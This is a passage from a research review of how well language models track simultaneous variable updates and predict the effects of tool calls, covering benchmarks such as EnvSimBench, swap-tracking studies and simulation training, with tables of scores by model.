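Gupta and colleagues gave the agents 50 tasks, each with a rule to follow, such as not assigning a user more than three active incidents. The tasks took 13 steps on average. In one condition, the agents saw only the tools' replies. In the other, they also saw an audit log listing every changed field with its old and new value.

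| Model | Completed, replies only | Completed without breaking a rule, replies only | Completed, with log | Completed without breaking a rule, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With replies only, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of them. With the log, it completed 29 and broke a rule in 14. The log helped, but no model completed even a third of the tasks without breaking a rule. The prompt asked the models to identify the tasks that the rules made impossible, but none did so correctly. The 50 tasks are variations on ten templates, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent tasks would.

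In a simpler test that required no planning, the models read a recorded series of actions and had to name the rule it broke and the action responsible. Four models, including GPT-5.1, got 4% to 6% right from the replies and 24% to 42% with the log. They did well when the series broke only one rule and worse when it broke several. The logs were also longer in those cases, averaging 109,000 tokens instead of 53,000, which may have contributed.

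Logs are not always available, because they cost money, slow the system down and often require special access. Gupta and colleagues therefore also asked three models to predict the log from the actions, which is the part of their study closest to EnvSimBench. The score is the number of correct entries divided by the number of distinct entries in the predicted and real logs combined. If a call makes five changes and a model lists four, three of them correctly, the two logs contain six distinct entries and the score is 3/6, or 50%.

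Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%, and GPT-5.1 averaged 18%. The models predicted the whole log exactly in 5–9% of cases, but never when the series was a single action. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models failed on these because they had no starting state.

GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes. For example, when an agent creates an incident, the software also writes to a table of performance measurements, and the models tended to miss this write. Gemini 3 Pro listed about the right number but scored no higher than Sonnet 4.5, so listing more changes is not enough if they are the wrong ones.

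Gupta and colleagues gave the models the structure of the tables, descriptions of the tools and some examples, but not the workflows. Even an expert could not derive the effects of a rule without knowing the rule. Like the ScratchWorld items that hid the program, the test shows that general knowledge is a poor substitute for the rules. It does not show that the models would fail to follow the rules if they had them, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that the models fill in what seems plausible instead of simulating the system.

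A single action can cause many changes. For example, one update to an incident produced 88 log entries in four tables, 78 of them for newly created records. This does not correspond to k = 88 in EnvSimBench, which counts a new record once, while the log lists each of its fields separately. Gupta and colleagues also left out many internal system tables, where some actions cause hundreds of further changes.

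### Old values in new calls

An agent can also lose track of values that the tools have reported correctly. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues studied this in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) using FuncBenchGen, a program that generates artificial tool-use tasks.

Each task provides functions with meaningless names, such as `func_yep`, and a few starting values. The agent must find a target value by calling the functions in a suitable order. Every value is a three-digit number. A function returns the correct number only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number without an error message. One wrong input therefore makes every result that depends on it wrong, even though each reply looks normal.

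GPT-5, the best of seven models, succeeded in 72.5% of tasks that required five functions, 38.2% of those that required ten and 15.0% of those that required twenty. Irrelevant functions hurt performance most when they shared variable types with the relevant ones, because the agent could then confuse their results.

Maekawa and colleagues sorted the faulty calls by cause. Between 67% and 81%, depending on the model, used a variable whose value the agent had not yet obtained. Another 18–33% used the wrong value for a variable that already had a value. In one run, GPT-5 obtained the right value in its fifth call, but in its ninth it used the output of an irrelevant function instead. Incorrect and stale values make up the smaller group, although the abstract emphasizes them. Maekawa and colleagues classify the larger group as calls made in the wrong order, but an agent that forgets which values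 it has could make the same mistake.

As a remedy, they had every function return its result along with a list of all the values obtained so far. The list adds no new information and repeats wrong numbers from earlier faulty calls. On tasks that required five functions and included up to 40 confusable ones, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The design implies 80 tasks, so GPT-5 went from solving 50 to solving 65. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 improved slightly at most.

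Much of GPT-5's difficulty was evidently in finding the right values in a long history, which a program can easily do for it. EnvSimBench already supplies the current values before every call, and the models still miss most updates with several changes. A list of known values can show an agent what earlier calls returned, but a simulator must still work out what the next call will change.

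## When variables exchange values: swaps, cycles and program traces

In a parallel assignment such as `a, b = b, a+b`, a variable's new value depends on another variable's old value. Most tool calls seem to be simpler. The calls that Liu and colleagues describe mainly fill fields with fixed values, values from the request, or clock times and generated identifiers, and none of them exchanges the values of two fields. Liu and colleagues do not classify their 400 items by whether they exchange values, so the share that do is unknown, but the examples suggest that most items set several largely unrelated fields.

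Suppose the library is holding book B7 for member M3 and book B8 for member M4, and the two members trade reservations. The trade changes two variables (k = 2), as does a call that closes the library on two dates. But the closure writes the same value to both variables, while the trade has to give each reservation the other's old value.

Exchanges are therefore a good test of the claim about EnvSimBench. They always change at least two variables together, and they don't need runtime values, log records or long code. If language models had a general inability to change several variables at once, it should show up in exchanges too.

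### Swaps and single moves

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) compares swaps with updates to a single variable. Three people stand on a line at known positions. In one version, two of them trade places at every step; in the other, one person moves a given number of units left or right. After up to ten steps, the model must say whether one person is to the left or right of another, so guessing would score about 50%. The comparison uses only questions whose answer differs from what it was at the start, so a model could not succeed by ignoring the updates.

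The table averages the published scores over one to ten steps, with 50 sequences at each length.

| Model | Swaps | Single moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B, with written reasoning | 85% | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, with written reasoning | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5, with written reasoning | 53% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, with written reasoning | 49% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B, no request to reason | 51% | 95% |

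These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast within each row is still informative. The three weakest models were close to guessing on swaps but followed single moves fairly well. Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern when it wasn't asked to reason, with a gap of 44 points between swaps and single moves.

The models' written answers suggest why. When people moved one at a time, the models often collected all of one person's moves and added them up, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This shortcut works because each move depends only on that person's own position. It doesn't work for swaps, because when A and C swap, C's new position depends on where A was standing at that moment. Some models used it anyway, including Llama 3 8B, which listed each person's swaps separately and ended up with B swapping places with B.

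The gap could therefore come from the dependence between variables rather than the number that change. Another task helps to separate the two. Three rooms each have a light, and pressing one of five switches sets two or three lights to fixed values, so several lights can change together but none takes its value from another. When not asked to reason, Llama 3 70B averaged 82% on the lights, where guessing scores about 50%, and 42% when three people swapped the objects in their hands, where guessing scores about 33%. With written reasoning, it averaged 98% on the lights and 80% on the swaps.

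Setting several lights at once was evidently much easier for this model than exchanging objects. But a light's state depends only on the last switch that controls it, so a model can take a shortcut by finding that one line and ignoring the rest.

Newer models still have trouble with swaps when they answer immediately. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) put four coloured objects in four locations and gave models a list of swaps such as "Swap the objects in B and C." They always asked about an object that the last swap had moved. They tested 33 models, some both with and without reasoning mode.

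With reasoning mode off, OpenAI's models could follow only four to seven swaps. Seven models were not reliable at any number of swaps. One of these, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the object's starting location in 9 of 15 answers and never applied a swap.

Dai and Fan also tested what the models could still do at and beyond the point where tracking broke down. The models correctly named the two locations in the last swap 89% of the time, and they found the object 96% of the time when the prompt stated the final arrangement. Beyond that point, their tracking accuracy was 20%, no better than guessing among four locations. They could read a swap and find an object in a stated arrangement, but they could not work out the arrangement from the sequence of swaps.

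A single swap is not always hard for a language model. When Dai and Fan ran Gemma 4 26B on their own machines, it answered every question correctly after one swap and 88% after two. The same model did badly when they ran it through a commercial service, and they could not explain the difference.

### Two thousand handoffs between sixteen slots

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested recent models on much longer chains of exchanges, this time with reasoning mode on. In their task, a warehouse has 16 slots, each holding one parcel, and a handoff rotates the contents of two, three or four slots at once. For example, `cycle=[S09, S11, S15]` moves the parcel in S09 to S11, the one in S11 to S15, and the one in S15 to S09. This changes three variables, and each takes the old value of another.

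The prompt lists the starting contents, the rules and 2,048 operations in order. Only operations marked "committed" in the "production" branch take effect, so the model has to ignore aborted operations and those in the "sandbox" branch. It must then name the parcel that ends up in one slot. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 such logs about warehouses and 20 about software releases, which follow the same rules under different names. In a control version, the prompt states the final contents of all the slots.

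| Model | Correct from the full log | Correct from the final contents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 (9 unfinished) | 40 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, pilot logs | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, pilot logs | 0 of 4 (4 unfinished) | 4 of 4 |

The unfinished answers reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens. In all 31 of its finished answers, Opus worked backwards from the queried slot, tracing the parcel back through each handoff. In six of the nine unfinished ones, it began to simulate all 16 slots from the start, which takes far more text. Sonnet 5 did the same on the pilot logs and got through only part of each.

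Guo and colleagues did not break accuracy down by the number of slots in a handoff. Every log mixes cycles of two, three and four slots, and the answer depends on a long chain of them, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which size caused it. They also did not test the main task at a range of lengths.

The length of the chain alone could explain Opus's score. In one of its failures, the parcel moved 210 times during the last 1,534 operations, which suggests about 280 moves over a whole log. If Opus traced each move correctly with probability 0.998, independently of the others, it would get 0.998^280 = 57% of the logs right. It got 18 of its 31 finished answers right, or 58%. One mistake in 500 moves is therefore enough to produce this score, and a model that accurate would almost certainly be able to update several slots together.

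Some smaller tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty was in finding the relevant operations. Sol failed on all four pilot logs but solved them all when Guo and colleagues removed every operation that did not affect the answer. It also solved them all when they kept the irrelevant operations but marked them as cancelled. Both versions preserved the full chain of moves, so Sol had as many exchanges to trace as before.

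Guo and colleagues started to repeat this test on the 40 main logs but ran out of credit with the model's provider after receiving 18 answers, 8 for the shortened logs and 10 for the logs with cancelled operations. All 18 were correct. They may not be a fair sample, but the contrast with 9 out of 40 is large.

A second experiment separated the effect of log length from the effect of dependence between distant lines. In its 1,024-line logs, some handoffs are "pending", meaning they take effect only if a later line confirms them. A confirmed handoff moves whatever the slots hold when it is confirmed, so a model has to connect two lines that may be hundreds of lines apart. The control version writes out each confirmed handoff in full at the line where it takes effect. Both versions apply the same exchanges at the same line numbers.

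Opus solved 12 of 17 logs with pending handoffs, 16 of 17 control logs, and all 17 when the prompt gave the final contents. It failed five logs only in the pending version and one only in the control version. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that distant dependencies add difficulty. The high control score also fits the simple calculation, since the queried parcel moved an average of 92 times in these logs and 0.998^92 is 83%.

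One of Opus's mistakes on the pending logs looks like an oversight. It concluded that no executed operation had touched slot S14 in almost the entire log. But near the end of that log, a committed handoff swaps S13 and S14, and two lines later is a confirmation of a pending handoff that includes S14.

### Old values and overwritten records

Guo and colleagues interpret many errors as "stale binding", in which a model answers with an old value of the right variable. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers on the main logs named a parcel that had been in the queried slot earlier, but this only weakly supports that interpretation. With 16 parcels and roughly 280 changes to a slot, almost every parcel will have been there, so nearly any wrong parcel would count as an old value.

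The evidence for stale binding is stronger on a simpler task, in which the text repeatedly assigns a new value to the same variable and the model only has to report the last one. After 256 old values, GPT-4o with brief written reasoning got 4 of 36 cases right and returned an old value in the other 32. It got all 36 right when the text was the same length but did not reassign the variable.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in reasoning mode, solved all 36 cases with reassignments. Long chains of exchanges thus remained hard for models released after other models had already mastered repeated overwriting.

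Guo and colleagues also compared updates to one field with updates to several. Of their 180 dialogues, a third replace a single value, a third change part of a three-field record and a third replace the whole record. Each dialogue mentions an old value and says it is obsolete. In dialogues worded by a language model, the small Qwen2.5-7B returned old values as follows.

| Type of update | Obsolete value mentioned far from the question | Obsolete value mentioned near the question |
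|---|---|---|
| Single value | 14 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Part of a record | 14 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Whole record | 11 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

Replacing a whole record was harder than replacing one value when the reminder was close, but not when it was far away. GPT-4o answered every question correctly under both conditions. Each question covered only one field, so a model could answer correctly without working out the rest of the record, which a state match would require.

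### Five variables in every line

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on changing several variables together. It tested the Code World Model (CWM), a language model trained on records of Python programs being executed. Given a program, CWM alternates between writing the next line to run and writing the values of the variables after that line has run.

The test programs give five variables starting values and then rearrange those values 8 to 128 times with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. A line can change the values of up to five variables, and k is the number that change. One program starts with the values 8, 4, 7, 8 and 7. Its first line changes them to 7, 7, 4, 8 and 8, so k = 4 because d stays at 8. The second line exchanges only a and e, so k = 2, and the third has k = 4 again. An answer is correct only if all five final values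 are right.

CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 steps. CWM writes out each line of code itself, even though the program is in the prompt, and most of its errors came from writing the wrong line rather than from computing the wrong values. In a shorter example with three variables, the program's line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` and then applied that line correctly.

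Rahmani therefore repeated the test and supplied the correct line at every step, so CWM only had to predict the values. CWM then got 90% of the programs right after 128 steps. If it carried its own values forward and its errors were independent, it updated all five variables correctly in about 99.9% of steps, since 0.999^128 is about 88%.

CWM's results are strong evidence against a general inability to change several variables together. The models in EnvSimBench got most calls with four changes wrong, but CWM made four-variable updates hundreds of times with almost no errors, even though the new values depended on one another. If changing four variables at once were enough to cause failure, CWM should have failed within a few lines.

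CWM had several advantages over the EnvSimBench models. It was trained on this kind of record, whereas they are general-purpose and had reasoning mode off. The values are also short numbers, and a single line states every change. In a tool call, the changes may be spread over many lines and several records, and the model has to find them all. CWM's result shows that a language model can learn to make joint updates, but other models may not make them as well.

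It also suggests where tool calls go wrong. CWM lost its place among up to 128 nearly identical lines, and GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked relevant handoffs among 2,048 operations. Models in EnvSimBench often left out the new log record. In ScratchWorld, models chose the wrong fields more often than the wrong values, even with the program visible. In all four cases, much of the difficulty may lie in working out which changes apply, and less in computing the new values.

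Rahmani also tested GPT-5 on the five-variable programs, and its accuracy also fell as the programs got longer. The comparison with CWM is uneven because Rahmani prompted GPT-5 to return only the final values, while CWM wrote out the state after every line.

### Errors in ordinary programs

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examines how models fail on more typical code than programs that only rearrange five variables. The study asked four reasoning models to predict the outputs of 427 solutions to programming problems, with 12 inputs per solution. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini, which the results section calls GPT-4o. They predicted between 85% and 98% of outputs correctly, depending on the model, the source of the problems and the type of input.

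The researchers then read the reasoning behind the failures and marked the line where it first departed from the real execution. For valid inputs, the published counts add up to 1,424 failures. In 746 of them (52%), the first mistake was in a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update. These statements probably make up much of the code, so they may not be unusually difficult.

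Computation errors caused the largest share of failures, about 47%. In one case, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 and used the wrong value in later steps. Misjudging the condition of a loop or an if-statement caused only 6%.

None of the taxonomy's nine categories covers simultaneous updates. The closest is "skipping statements", where a model leaves out a required step. In Abdollahi and colleagues' example, Gemini skipped lines inside a loop that update a value, so its final result was wrong. A model that misses a field in a tool call may be making the same kind of mistake.

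The lack of an error category for simultaneous updates is only weak evidence that models handle them well. The researchers built their categories from the failures they saw and do not report how many lines in their programs change several variables at once. They could also have classified an error in such a line as a computation error or a skipped statement.

The type of value can matter more than the amount of structure around it. Rahmani had CWM apply five functions in a row to a single value. CWM made no mistakes on 70 programs with numbers, lists and other non-text types. On text it got only 25% right, though it had averaged 95.3% on the same text functions one at a time. If the errors at each step had been independent, it would have got about 79% right (0.953^5).

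Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. Token boundaries depend on the surrounding characters, so a separator such as "-." can be one token on its own but merge into other tokens inside a longer string. A change to the text can therefore alter how all of it is split into tokens. Tool calls also store names, messages and identifiers as text, but they mostly copy these values unchanged, so the effect on EnvSimBench may be small.

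### A theoretical limit on steps

Theory gives a reason to expect language models to have trouble with long chains of exchanges. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each processing all the tokens in parallel. A model that answers immediately therefore has the same number of sequential processing stages for 10 swaps as for 10,000.

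Some problems need only a fixed number of stages, however long they get. If two items keep trading places, their final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a model can count all the swaps in parallel. Mathematicians also know methods of this kind for three and four items. They know none for arbitrary rearrangements of five items, and complexity theorists generally expect that none exists. This is why Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) used rearrangements of five items to study the limits of language models, and why the test programs for CWM have five variables.

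The theoretical limit concerns the number of steps. Five variables can be rearranged in only 120 ways, and a single rearrangement takes a fixed amount of work, so the theory does not predict that a model will fail on one tool call that changes all five.

The theory also does not explain failures at the lengths in these experiments. A model could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 rearrangements and 11 rounds for 2,048, and large models have dozens of layers. But training may not lead a model to such a method. The models that Dai and Fan tested without reasoning mode lost track of four objects after a handful of swaps, even though the theory does not rule out tracking four objects through any number of swaps.

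Writing intermediate steps removes the limit in principle. According to Rezaee and colleagues' summary of the theory, a transformer that is allowed to write as many steps as it needs can use its own text as memory. Dai and Fan's results agree with this. Of the 13 models they tested with reasoning mode both on and off, 12 could follow more swaps with it on.

### Gathering the operations at the end

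In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B to find out whether they keep a running state as they read short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what each box contains, describes objects being added, removed or moved from one box to another, and ends with a question about the contents of one box.

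Tang and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activity. If CodeLlama updated all seven boxes as it processed the text, a probe at the end of the text should be able to predict every object's location. Such a probe was right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. A probe that only predicted whether an object was in the queried box was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

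The model therefore seems to gather the relevant operations only once it knows which box the question is about. Tang and colleagues looked for evidence that it then applies them one after another in successive layers, but found none. They conclude that it combines them in parallel at the last token.

This method can fail when the order or location of an operation matters. The models handled a removal by marking the object as removed, without properly connecting the mark to a particular box. In the original texts, every object appears only once, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations where the shortcut should give the wrong answer, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

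| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that does not contain it, and asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes only one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The larger model handled the returning peach almost perfectly but still made many errors in the other two situations. When Tang and colleagues erased the removal mark inside CodeLlama, the missing object reappeared in 66% of its failures with the hat and 73% with the pills. This shows that the mark helped cause the errors.

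Dai and Fan found signs of a stored state in a different model. They gave Gemma 4 26B two swaps and, without changing the text, replaced its internal activity around the second swap with activity from a slightly different history. On questions where the two histories led to different answers, the model gave the other history's answer 42% of the time, compared with 22% after a control replacement. It still reported the first swap correctly in every case, so the replacement changed the tracked locations rather than the model's reading of the text.

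The two findings may be compatible. The box texts name the object that each operation affects ("Remove the jar from Box 2"), so a model can search for the jar later. A line such as "Swap the objects in B and C" names no object, so a model can't identify which ones moved unless it has tracked what B and C contain. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects may make models less likely to build up a state, though no experiment has compared the two wordings in the same model.

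A model can also answer wrongly when the correct value is present in its internal state. Guo and colleagues studied cases where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B returned an old value of an overwritten variable. A probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. In Qwen, attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, favoured the old values more strongly in failures than in correct answers. Shifting attention towards the current value raised Llama's accuracy from 42% to 89%. The shift required a program that had already identified the current value, so it tests the explanation but is not a practical repair.

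Models in EnvSimBench must gather the effects of a single call from its code, with no history to track and without a question that identifies the relevant fields. If a model retrieves information mainly when something in the prompt makes it relevant, it could easily find the field that the tool is named for and never look for the line that writes the log. Nobody has yet examined a model's internals during a tool call to see whether this happens.

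## Whether model size, reasoning or training closes the gap

Liu and colleagues write that the gap is "orthogonal to model scale and general reasoning ability". If this is literally true, neither a model's size nor its score on a reasoning test would help predict how many state-changing calls it gets right, and developers could not expect larger or more capable models to be better simulators.

To show this, a study would need many models of known size, a separate reasoning score for each, and a near-zero correlation between both measures and accuracy on state-changing calls. EnvSimBench tests seven large models, and Liu and colleagues do not report such a correlation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models. The models' overall state-match scores are also within ten points of each other, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

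Seven models would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely in any case. If the measured correlation were exactly zero, the usual 95% interval would still run from about −0.75 to 0.75. Narrowing it to ±0.3 would take about 43 models.

The main argument that reasoning and simulation ability are independent rests on a single case, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its low state match shows that a good reasoner can be a poor simulator, which is a much weaker claim.

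### Qwen models from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters

The most direct evidence on size comes from four models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which Liu and colleagues tested without reasoning mode or further training. The models range from 4 billion (4B) to 397 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The last row of the table shows an older 4B model that Liu and colleagues later fine-tuned. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

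| Model | Right on 100 unchanged calls | Right on 300 changed calls | Overall state match | Overall reply match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95 | 45 | 35.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 | 54 | 38.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 19 | 29.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100 | 69 | 42.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before fine-tuning | 51 | 67 | 29.5% | 27.0% |

Reply match rises steadily with size, but state match does not. The 27B model got 19 changed calls right, fewer than half as many as the 4B model, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On calls with three to six changes, the 27B model matched 58.5% of the replies but only 2% of the states. It may have written the list of changes in the wrong format, but Liu and colleagues print none of its answers, so readers can't check.

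State match shows no clear trend with size across the four models. It would rise with size if the 27B model were left out, but four models are too few to tell whether that model is an exception. The ranking by size also depends on how size is measured, because the 397B model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Ranked by parameters used per token, the 27B model may be the largest of the four.

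### An untrained small model that keeps up with the largest

Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, meaning that it was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It got 67 of the 300 changed calls right, nearly matching the best of the seven large models, which got 69. This is surprising for such a small model. On the 200 calls with three to six changes, it scored 22.5%, while the best large models scored 17.5%. That lead is only ten calls, so it could be chance.

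The base model was far worse on unchanged calls, perhaps because it lists changes more readily than models trained to follow instructions. That would fit the trade-off in ScratchWorld, where models that found more of the real changes also tended to invent more. Badly formatted answers could also account for some of the base model's errors. But neither possibility explains how it got every value right on 45 calls with three to six changes.

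Models with the same overall score can fail in different ways. Qwen3.5-27B and the base model both got 118 of 400 calls right (29.5%). One almost never predicts a change that didn't happen, but it also rarely predicts a real change correctly. The other gets half of the calls where nothing changed wrong, but does as well as GPT-5.4 on calls where something did.

The base model's result may mean that size does not help at all with this task. Alternatively, nearly every model may solve the same easy calls and fail the same hard ones, as the similar scores at k = 2 suggested, which would let a small model tie with a large one.

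### Reasoning mode

Liu and colleagues also ran the seven large models with reasoning mode on. All of them still got 99% or 100% of the unchanged calls right. The table shows their results on the changed calls.

| Model | Right of 300, reasoning off | Right of 300, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30 (10.0%) | 57 (19.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 (17.3%) | 59 (19.7%) |
| GLM-5 | 64 (21.3%) | 66 (22.0%) |
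| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 (22.7%) | 67 (22.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 (22.7%) | 68 (22.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 (22.7%) | 72 (24.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 69 (23.0%) | 74 (24.7%) |

DeepSeek nearly doubled its score, and the other six models' scores changed by at most seven calls. The difference between the best and worst scores fell from 13 points to less than six.

Much of DeepSeek's deficit disappeared once it could write out intermediate steps, so its low score was partly a result of the setting. This weakens the argument based on DeepSeek. If its good results on reasoning benchmarks came from reasoning mode, the original comparison was between the same model with and without reasoning.

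The small gains elsewhere may mean that the models cannot trace several changes through code, even step by step. Or scores may have a ceiling, because many of the calls have no answer that a model could work out exactly from the prompt. A ceiling would explain why the weakest model gained most while the others stayed where they were.

Runtime values alone cannot explain a ceiling of 25% on calls with three or more changes, because they limit the score to only roughly 77%. Missing code in the prompts could lower the limit further, but nobody has measured by how much. One of the small models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned got 94 of the 300 changed calls right (31%), so 25% is not an absolute limit. But its training on similar software might have taught it conventions that the prompt leaves out. Both explanations could therefore be partly right. Repeating the test with the clock readings,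 the generated identifiers and each tool's complete class in the prompt would help to separate them.

### Reasoning when the answer can be worked out

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) leaves far less room for a ceiling of this kind. It uses six small Python services that behave the same way on every run, and time passes only when a call or an edit moves the clock. The model sees a service's code, some earlier calls with their replies, and one change to the code or the stored data. It then predicts the replies to 40 further calls. In one scenario, an edit makes a service reject requests of size 1, which also leaves its counters lower when later requests arrive.

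The main score counts only replies that differ because of the change, so a reply that ignores the change gets no credit. Zhang ran a controlled comparison of reasoning mode off and on for only one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash.

| What the model sees of earlier calls in the series | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Recent calls with their correct replies | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Nothing | 24.6% | 34.5% |

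On CTE-Bench, reasoning added almost 19 points when the model could see the correct replies. Low scores on EnvSimBench therefore do not show that reasoning is useless for predicting what software will do. But CTE-Bench scores replies, not complete states, and does not sort calls by how many changes they make. An update to the model could also have contributed to the gain, because the runs without reasoning date from April 2026 and those with reasoning from July.

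Zhang also tested Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B scored 54.3% when it saw correct replies, DeepSeek V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) scored 61.2% on the full set, and Kimi K2.5 (1.1 trillion) scored 61.7%. Zhang says the results support no conclusion about scale. The scores are consistent with a modest benefit from size, but the three models come from different developers.

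### More reasoning with the program hidden

In ScratchWorld, Lin varied the reasoning effort of two models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the synthetic one-step items. The models could not see the program, so extra reasoning could only improve their guesses about its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest setting turns reasoning off, while Claude Opus 5's still allows some.

| Setting, lowest to highest | Opus 5, changed-field F1 | Opus 5, unchanged correct | GPT-5.6 Sol, changed-field F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged correct |
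|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 56% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 69% | 0.0% | 88% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 80% | 10.0% | 82% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 86% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 94% | 14.0% | 80% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored exactly the same as a program that always answers "no change". With more reasoning, it began to predict changes, some of them correctly, but it also began to make mistakes on unchanged items. Opus 5 already predicted many changes at the lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning mainly stopped it from predicting changes that did not occur.

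There are only 17 changed items, so the dips at Opus 5's second setting and GPT-5.6 Sol's fifth may come from a few fields. The movement on the 50 unchanged items is stronger evidence, at least for Opus 5.

Lin then gave both models a command line and file tools, but neither the program nor the Scratch virtual machine. The published precision and recall show how small the effects were:

- Opus 5 went from 9 correct changes out of 27 listed to 12 out of 32. Its accuracy on unchanged items fell from 94% to 86%.
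- GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3 correct changes out of 10 listed to 2 out of 5, and its accuracy on unchanged items rose from 80% to 84%.

General-purpose tools could not replace the missing rules. With the virtual machine and the complete project, either model could have run the game and copied the result.

### Training on text worlds

The best evidence that size and training matter comes from Li, Wang and colleagues' *From Word to World*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They fine-tuned small models to predict how five text environments respond to an agent. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the next observation and was also right about whether the task had succeeded. The table compares one of the trained models with the best of seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were given three examples in the prompt.

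| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Accuracy improved predictably with the amount of training data. In the first three environments, it levelled off at around 20,000 recorded runs. On WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and on StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples.

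Li and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In environments with a limited set of rules and objects, 1.5 billion parameters were nearly enough, but in more open-ended environments, performance kept improving with size. A test of model size could therefore find no effect in a simple environment but a clear effect in a varied one.

Among the prompted models, the generally stronger model was not always the better simulator. Without examples, GPT-5 matched 13.1% of the SciWorld observations, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini matched 40.7%. Exact matching counts different wording as an error, which may explain part of this gap. With three examples, GPT-5 matched 44.3% of the TextWorld observations and GPT-4o-mini matched 11.4%.

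These results contradict independence as a general claim about simulation, but they do not directly test simultaneous updates. Li and colleagues did not sort their items by the number of changes, and they scored what the agent sees, not the full state. They also tested the models in the same environments used for training, although in ALFWorld the models handled new layouts and room types well.

Alibaba's Qwen Team trained much larger models for the same purpose in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026). The training data covered more than ten million runs in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and tool calls. GPT-5.2 scored each prediction out of 100 by comparing it with the real response.

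| Size | Before simulation training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 35B | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| 397B | 54.7 | 58.7 |

Both size and training helped, and the trained 35B model scored higher than the untrained 397B one. Training narrowed the larger model's lead from 7.0 points to 2.3. Unlike state match, the scoring gives partial credit and accepts any clock time or generated identifier in a valid format. It also rewards realistic style, so some of the gain may come from more convincing wording.

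### What fine-tuning changed in EnvSimBench

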